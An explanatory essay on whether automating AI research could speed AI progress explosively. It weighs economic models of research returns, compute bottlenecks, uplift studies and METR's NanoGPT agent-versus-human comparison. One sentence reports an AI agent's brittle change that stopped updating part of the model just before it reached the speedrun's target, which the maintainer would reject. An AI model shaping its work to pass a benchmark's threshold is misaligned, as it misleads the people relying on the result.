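| Growth of efficiency | Staff double each year | Staff triple each year |
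|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold a year | 3.3 | 2.1 |

This calculation combines efficiency figures and staff numbers from different years, so it is a test of sensitivity, not a new estimate. It shows why Ho thinks that correcting the older threefold figure makes an explosion look more likely. But the correction only supports that conclusion if researchers produced the extra progress, and Ho suspects that much of it came from better data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars. If so, counting only researchers leaves out an input that was growing quickly, and r comes out too high.

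### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other bottleneck.

They average the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, the growth rate rises by 31% each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone is cutting the cost of training. The growth rate rises tenfold after eight and a half doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take 17 months in total.

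The weak point in Chan and colleagues' calculation is its λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Yet they list duplicated effort among the reasons why extra researchers should achieve less and less. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the pace of progress takes about three years to rise tenfold, twice as long as the 17 months they calculate. Their result also depends on the starting rate, a doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold growth a year. Starting from threefold growth a year would lengthen the 17 months to more than two years. Neither change would turn the acceleration into a slowdown, which would require a lower r.

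How long r stays at its current value also matters. By the time the pace is ten times as fast, efficiency has risen about 360-fold on the same chips. That is a little over three years of progress at the starting rate, so most of the growth the equation predicts is still to come. Predicted efficiency becomes infinite about two months later, so the equation must stop holding by then.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limits lie just above human ability, because humans are only the first species clever enough to do science and still gain from larger populations and more specialisation. By their reasoning, an explosion is also more likely if full automation comes soon, because researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements by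 then.

The equation may not hold for long either. Economists have tested it mainly on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year, with gradually expanding research workforces. An explosion would involve far faster growth and more research labour than has ever existed. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

### How much credit belongs to computing power

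All the historical estimates of r come from years when laboratories were adding chips as well as people. Better hardware let researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to labour in these estimates may be due to computing power. If the stock of chips were fixed, that part of the progress would stop.

Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and chips for experiments. They assume that each has been tripling every year, as has algorithmic efficiency, which puts the return to research, r, at about 1. But this is the return to increasing researchers and chips together. If only labour increases, r is smaller by the share of progress that comes from chips.

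Spending offers a rough guide to that share, because a company that spends efficiently divides its budget according to how much each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour's share is a third, r falls to about 0.3 when efficiency triples each year and to about 0.7 when it rises tenfold. Even with tenfold growth, r would reach 1 only if labour's share were nearly half. This arithmetic is rough, because the split could change greatly once AI labour became abundant, but it is enough to overturn the favourable central estimates.

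Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision corresponds to efficiency doubling about every nine months. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis that found a doubling every 16 months. That analysis measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it is less likely to count gains that appear only in larger models. With the same growth in researchers, the slower rate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8. The two analyses cover different years, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the correction is large enough to bring r below the threshold.

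There is similar evidence for language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest may come from improvements that work better at larger scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the resulting estimates of pretraining progress are 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Researchers invented the methods that benefit from scale, so these gains are not due to chips alone. But an AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could not keep building larger models to get the same gains.

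The objection has limits. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in the computing power used to train them, which is hard to explain if software progress depends mainly on scale. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Chan and colleagues say that most estimates of r leave out gains from post-training. If so, the omission biases those estimates downward.

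More historical data of the same kind will not easily separate the effects of labour and computing power, because the two have increased together. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

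## How much research labour AI can replace

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Today it does only part, and partial automation has a limit of its own. Suppose that a project takes a hundred days, and that people spend eighty of them writing code and running tests. If AI makes those tasks instant, the other work still takes twenty days, so the project goes five times as fast. In general, when a share s of the work becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of

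1 / (1 − s)

If AI did 90% of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go ten times as fast. The limit is 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The limit doubles each time the remaining work halves, so automating the last few tasks can add more speed than automating all the earlier ones. Tasks rarely become instant, though. If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project ten times as fast, that work still takes eight days. The whole project then takes 28 days, which is only 3.6 times as fast.

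Even the fivefold figure assumes that people who used to write code can do the remaining work just as well. If eighty members of a team can only write code and the other twenty choose what to test, instant coding does not help the twenty choose any faster. On the other hand, a team may be able to do more of the work that AI makes easy and less of the rest. If tests take almost no time or money, researchers can run fifty of them instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore treats AI's effect on a field as depending on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

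The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which research on software and hardware could in principle become explosive, even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation advances quickly enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

Code review is already one such task at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so Anthropic has its AI model, Claude, check proposed changes as well. When Anthropic tested this on old code, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. Claude's reviews remove some of the bottleneck, but they can't yet replace human review because they miss about two-thirds of such bugs.

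### Why more agents may not help

An AI company can add researchers by running more copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. But they warn that the most valuable research may be hard to divide among so many workers.

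Suppose ten of a project's hundred days go on steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. A thousand agents can share the other ninety days' work, but the project still takes just over ten days. A million agents would save only about two more hours. Agents that think faster would also shorten the dependent steps, except for time spent waiting for experiments. The agents could also prepare for every possible result in advance, but ten steps with two possible results each make 1,024 paths. Duplicated work reduces the gain further. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier example, a hundred times as many researchers make only 16 times as much progress in a year.

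Parallel work can still be very effective on a problem with a clear score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, several Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%.

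The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search well for ways to reach a given goal, but gives little evidence about whether they can choose a good one.

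### Carrying out ideas and choosing them

Anthropic thinks AI can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them in choosing goals. To test the first skill, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

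However, AI is not reliably better at all such work. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in both its judgement and its execution. The division between execution and judgement is useful but inexact.

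Anthropic has a more direct test of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

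Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often the models would do better in everyday research. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% among the best evidence for acceleration without mentioning this selection. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in everyday research, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for a model like Mythos Preview to match them overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because it compares models on the same moments.

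Poor research judgement matters less if little progress depends on it. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company therefore expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement.

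Suppose choosing research directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI never gets good enough to help with it. Automating everything else would still be an enormous change, but it would make research at most 20 times as fast. For the speed-up to keep compounding, the work left to people would have to keep shrinking, or AI would have to help them do it faster.

### What the uplift studies measure

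Uplift is the factor by which using AI multiplies a person's or team's research output. The most reliable way to measure it is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the size of the developers' error is a reason to distrust later surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

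METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result excludes a slowdown. METR considers its central estimate a bad proxy for AI's real effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part while others held back tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, according to its statement in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, and the true speed-up was probably larger. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

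Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is about 40 times as fast, but if the researcher would never have spent a week on it, the dashboard is probably worth far less than a week's work. The median self-reported increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts that the true increase was so large. If these workers misjudged AI's benefit as the earlier developers did, the figure is too high. It may still be too low for leading AI companies, whose staff may have better models and more practice.

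Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company surveyed 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction excludes extra projects people took on only because they had AI, but people may still misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the figure to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, say it is very likely an overestimate.

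The poll also leaves out useful work that people would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes saved labour only to the extent that the company would otherwise have paid someone to make them.

Even a true fourfold uplift would speed up AI progress by less than four times. If the extra output brought as much duplication as hiring extra researchers, then with a λ of 0.6, four times the labour would make progress 2.3 times as fast. The gain would be smaller still if researchers ran short of chips for their experiments.

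Lines of code are the weakest evidence, although they give the most impressive figures. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason for padding. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

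The 80% can't be put into the formula for Amdahl's law either, because the formula uses the share of the original working time that AI has saved. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640. The other 160 lines are more than the engineer's entire former output, though some are automatically generated and some may be Claude's work that the company failed to trace. Claude has added a great deal of code as well as replacing some of what people wrote, and nobody knows how much of the extra code speeds up research. If coding used to take half of the working time and now goes eight times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8.

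### What AI does without people

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. It is a more direct measure of replaced labour than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development notes that the company's own models made the ratings. An AI rater can easily miss guidance that people gave in conversation and never wrote down. The share is also based on current work, which includes tasks that people would not have done before. Even if 26% of the original work had become instant, that alone would have made research only 1.35 times as fast.

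Claude also judged the success of its own coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. But someone had to notice the problem and decide it was worth solving.

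METR (2026) compared people and agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public competition, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated what further progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that improved speed by a combined 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% to match what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That is probably too low, because it leaves out about 500 more hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas during the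 year.

METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 and five days to improve a record from March 2026. The budget covered running the AI and testing its ideas. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. People would have needed about $2,500 and $3,750 to achieve the same gains. Experiments used 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less.

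The competition's maintainer said he would reject several of the changes as brittle, including one that stopped updating part of the model just before it reached the target. He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

METR summarises the comparison as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The small size of the improvement does not depend on that estimate.

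Agents look much cheaper on other tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what people would cost. The speedrun is more like frontier research than those tasks are, because an agent must improve on two years of work by competing experts to succeed. However, the speedrun's model is far smaller than a commercial one.

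The NanoGPT result is already out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. In a separate note on measuring ability, METR (2026) says there is some reason to think that new models gain most at high budgets, where older ones did worst. METR also didn't test people and AI working together, although most research with AI now happens this way.

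### Picking the low apples

The improvements agents find are often real but shallow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to a robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, including some that people have missed, but it can't pick the higher ones however long it works. People are slower but can reach the whole tree.

Their equation, with new letters to avoid confusion with r and λ, is:

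improvements left = q × e^(−uH − vG) + (1 − q) × e^(−uH)

H is spending on people and G is spending on agents. People find new improvements at rate u and agents at rate v, and q is the share of improvements that agents can find. The first term covers the easy improvements, which both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements. For each $1,000 spent on them, people find about 1% of all remaining improvements, while agents find about 10% of the remaining improvements within their reach. The table shows what each would find working alone.

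| Money spent | Found by agents | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $40,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $80,000 | 30% | 55% |

People overtake the agents at about $34,000 of spending, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. Spending a second $34,000 on agents would yield only another 1% of the improvements, while spending it on people would yield about 20%. So even when one agent is worth as much as one person, two agents may be worth less than two people.

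The cheapest plan is to spend the first $13,500 on agents and the rest on people. People alone would have needed about $25,100 to make the same progress as the agents, so the agents save $11,600. After that, people make the same percentage progress per dollar as before. Models in which AI makes researchers more productive, or replaces them completely, imply a lasting acceleration, whereas in this model each new generation of AI gives a single jump. Overall progress might still look smooth, because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries can open up more easy improvements.

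The NanoGPT results are consistent with much of this. People consistently needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain, while agents gained less from each extra dollar. Newer agents also found improvements that older ones could not. The model helps explain why Mythos Preview could make fresh code run 52 times as fast, while Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% on code that experts had been improving for two years. The model also fits an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, for a combined improvement of 11%.

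The evidence that agents reach a fixed limit is weaker. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept making roughly the same gain each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Those returns diminish steeply, but if the agents had a fixed limit, their gains should eventually almost stop. METR also did not report whether a second agent, starting where the first had finished, would make much smaller gains.

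The size of the agents' contribution is uncertain too. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents could advance well-studied problems by the equivalent of a week of professional work; in another, they said a month. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would pay for only 22 hours of such work. The earlier estimate may have relied too much on published successes, but the NanoGPT test may be too harsh, because its starting code already included some improvements by AI. Cunningham and Shetty worked on both the test and the model, so the two are not independent.

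Another weakness of the model is that it is consistent with a stall at almost any point, because an easy improvement is defined as one that an agent can find. To make a forecast with it, someone would have to estimate in advance how many improvements are just beyond what agents can find now.

The number of apples just above the robot's reach also determines whether agents could keep improving themselves. In an extended version of the model, the robot grows taller as it picks apples. If there are many just above its reach, each round of picking lets it reach even more in the next, and progress can continue without people. If there are few, the robot stops growing until people find something new. In terms of METR's time horizon, Cunningham and Shetty say that progress sustains itself only if each doubling helps agents find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon.

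Agents are likely to do best where they can test ideas with little computing power, such as in writing better prompts or tools for an existing model. Improving pretraining is harder because a change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes a lot of time and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show how this uneven progress could produce a temporary "growth spurt". If two necessary parts of a process use equal amounts of computing power and agents make one of them need almost none, the total falls by about half, but it can't fall much further until someone improves the other part.

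## Whether research runs short of computing power

A researcher with an idea for a better AI training method needs chips to test it. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, and a useful experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a week. The laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, so each researcher gets one every ten weeks. If a million AI researchers shared the same chips, each would get one about every 190 years.

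The AI researchers could make better use of limited computing power by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning more from each result. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the sceptic's answer that such savings run out eventually and that later improvements take more experiments than earlier ones, because ideas get harder to find. On this view, progress with a fixed stock of chips would then slow down however many researchers there were.

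### How laboratories divide their chips

Laboratories spend far more on exploratory work than on the training runs that produce finished models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. People usually describe the other 90% as spending on experiments, but it also paid for basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. No public figures break it down further.

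Epoch AI estimated the $5 billion from press reports of documents shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. It added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

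Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments than during a big training run.

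AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, has the leading company using only 5–10% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. In practice, the share used to run AI researchers is rising. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

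### The ceiling

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it is:

pace of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured so that today's amount is 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of computing power today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable, and enough extra labour makes up for any shortage of computing power. If ρ is 0, extra labour always helps, but each tenfold increase multiplies the pace of research by the same modest factor. If ρ is below 0, research needs both, and more labour alone can raise the pace only up to a ceiling.

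When ρ is negative, the L^ρ in the formula shrinks towards zero as labour grows (with ρ at −1, it is 1/L), so with today's chips the pace approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is one half, so a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. The table shows how many times faster progress would go with more labour and the same chips.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
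|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI based their version of the objection on a study of American manufacturing that implied a ρ of −0.4, which would put the ceiling at about 6.

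Davidson uses equal weights throughout and considers α less important than ρ, but α also has a large effect on the ceiling. Computing power's share of research spending is a rough guide to α, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. If ρ is −0.2, raising α from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

A burst of progress is still possible with a ceiling on the speed-up. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, β is 0.4 as in the earlier example, and unlimited AI labour raises the pace 32-fold overnight. The pace then falls as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its original level after a little over two years. By then efficiency has risen about 5,800-fold, which would have taken almost eight years at the old pace. If the ceiling is fourfold, the burst lasts about 1.7 years and raises efficiency 32-fold, which would otherwise have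 taken about three years.

More chips also raise the ceiling, because once labour is abundant, doubling the chips doubles the pace of research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The argument about ceilings is therefore about what software could do in the months or years before many more chips arrive.

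### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this relationship for AI laboratories. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will increase its computing power per worker by σ%. There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1, because labour then cannot replace computing power easily enough to avoid one.

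The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill use this case as a baseline, and it cuts their estimates of r to between about 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which would mean that a human team of fixed size would keep speeding up without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

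Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each laboratory and year they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research. They then fitted the equation twice, once with computing power as the input and once with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. In the second version, an experiment needs more computing power as those models grow.

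| Data used | σ if the input is computing power | σ if the input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

If the main estimate in the middle column is right, clever researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

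The same history can support both views. Suppose the price of computing power halves and wages stay the same, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. An hour on a chip now costs half as much, but an experiment at a hundredth of the frontier's size costs twice as much. Suppose the laboratory also spends a growing share of its budget on computing power. If only the amount of computing power matters, the laboratory has replaced people with computing power as it became cheaper. But the share could also have grown because experiments must keep up with the frontier, in which case the laboratory had to pay more for experiments that people could not replace.

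Whitfill and Wu give a reason for preferring each version. The data for the first are better. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

The paper describes all its checks as giving similar results, but the estimate of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. The 0.89 estimate has a margin of error that includes 1, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 300. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude a σ below 1. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

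The second version has a more serious problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing power. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, at every laboratory and in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A much higher ratio wouldn't affect the result if it stayed constant. But they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, because they have in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training computing power also ends up on both sides of the equation, which leaves a relationship between staff numbers and prices. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence that experiments are a bottleneck, although the reason for suspecting one still stands.

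### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed of progress that he finds implausibly low. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a laboratory today, he thinks progress would go at least ten times as fast, and he leans towards at least thirty times. They could improve every part of the software, run smaller experiments and propose far better ideas. He notes that a washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. He based these figures on discussions with AI researchers, not on measurements, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

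Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of workers and machines. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, but this helps only if there is a method that needs few experiments.

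The economic estimates count workers without adjusting for their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If they had today's chips in mind, the ceiling must be above six, which with equal weights rules out a ρ of −0.4 or lower, though eight guesses are not much evidence. The formula also treats abler workers only as more labour, which brings progress closer to the ceiling without raising it. They would have to get more out of each chip to raise the ceiling.

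Better algorithms might let the same chips run more experiments, so research labour and the number of experiments would both grow during an explosion. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest models, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

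This is his best argument, but it relies on progress not having slowed. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that a moderate slowdown could easily go unnoticed. The measured rate may also have stayed high because old ideas produce larger gains in larger models.

Finally, Davidson argues that researchers need only one way around the bottleneck. They might learn from small experiments, improve the tools around an existing model or have AI generate better training data. But methods that need little computing power may bring only limited gains. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson reported that his team at the University of Chicago had found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good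 at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Davidson concludes that computing power probably won't prevent an explosion from starting but could well stop it later. He says it makes little difference whether ρ is 0 or −0.2 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under his formula, a thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace of research 32-fold if ρ is 0 and 10-fold if it is −0.2, so the bottleneck would be noticeable earlier than he suggests. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. In the earlier example with a 32-fold ceiling, a rise of that size would take seven years, so his forecast requires either a higher ceiling or a much slower increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas.

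### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose a trial with randomly chosen computing budgets, which would measure ρ directly, but only if the budgets differed enormously. In the table of ceilings, ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.8 times as fast if it is −0.2, a difference that a trial with a few dozen teams could hardly detect. The gap is wider with a thousand times the labour per chip, which makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2.

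Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in experiments that vary the amount of research labour. A laboratory could fix the chips available for testing ideas and vary the number of agents from ten to ten thousand, a thousandfold increase that no company could match by hiring people for a trial. METR's NanoGPT runs came close to this, but each agent's budget covered both its thinking and its tests, so the runs don't show what more thinking alone would have achieved.

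Ho and Whitfill's other proposal is to test the same innovations in small and large training runs and see how often results from the small runs correctly predict which ones work in the large runs. This bears on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. In their equation, a laboratory that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant advantage of this kind doesn't change their conclusion, but if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating from small runs, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips.

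The obstacle is cost. Checking whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, so few organisations can do it.

### When better algorithms need bigger models

Even if AI researchers could find new algorithms without running experiments, they might still need more chips to benefit from those algorithms, because some help only in large models.

The clearest evidence comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, described by Epoch AI, that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In very small training runs of 10^15 calculations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power to reach the same accuracy. In runs thirty times as large, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, about the scale of the leading models in the study's data, gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from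 two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Measured efficiency can therefore grow steadily without a steady supply of inventions. In these results, the transformer's advantage rises about fourfold each time the training run grows thirtyfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the relationship held at every size, that growth would almost double the transformer's measured advantage every year, even if nobody improved the transformer.

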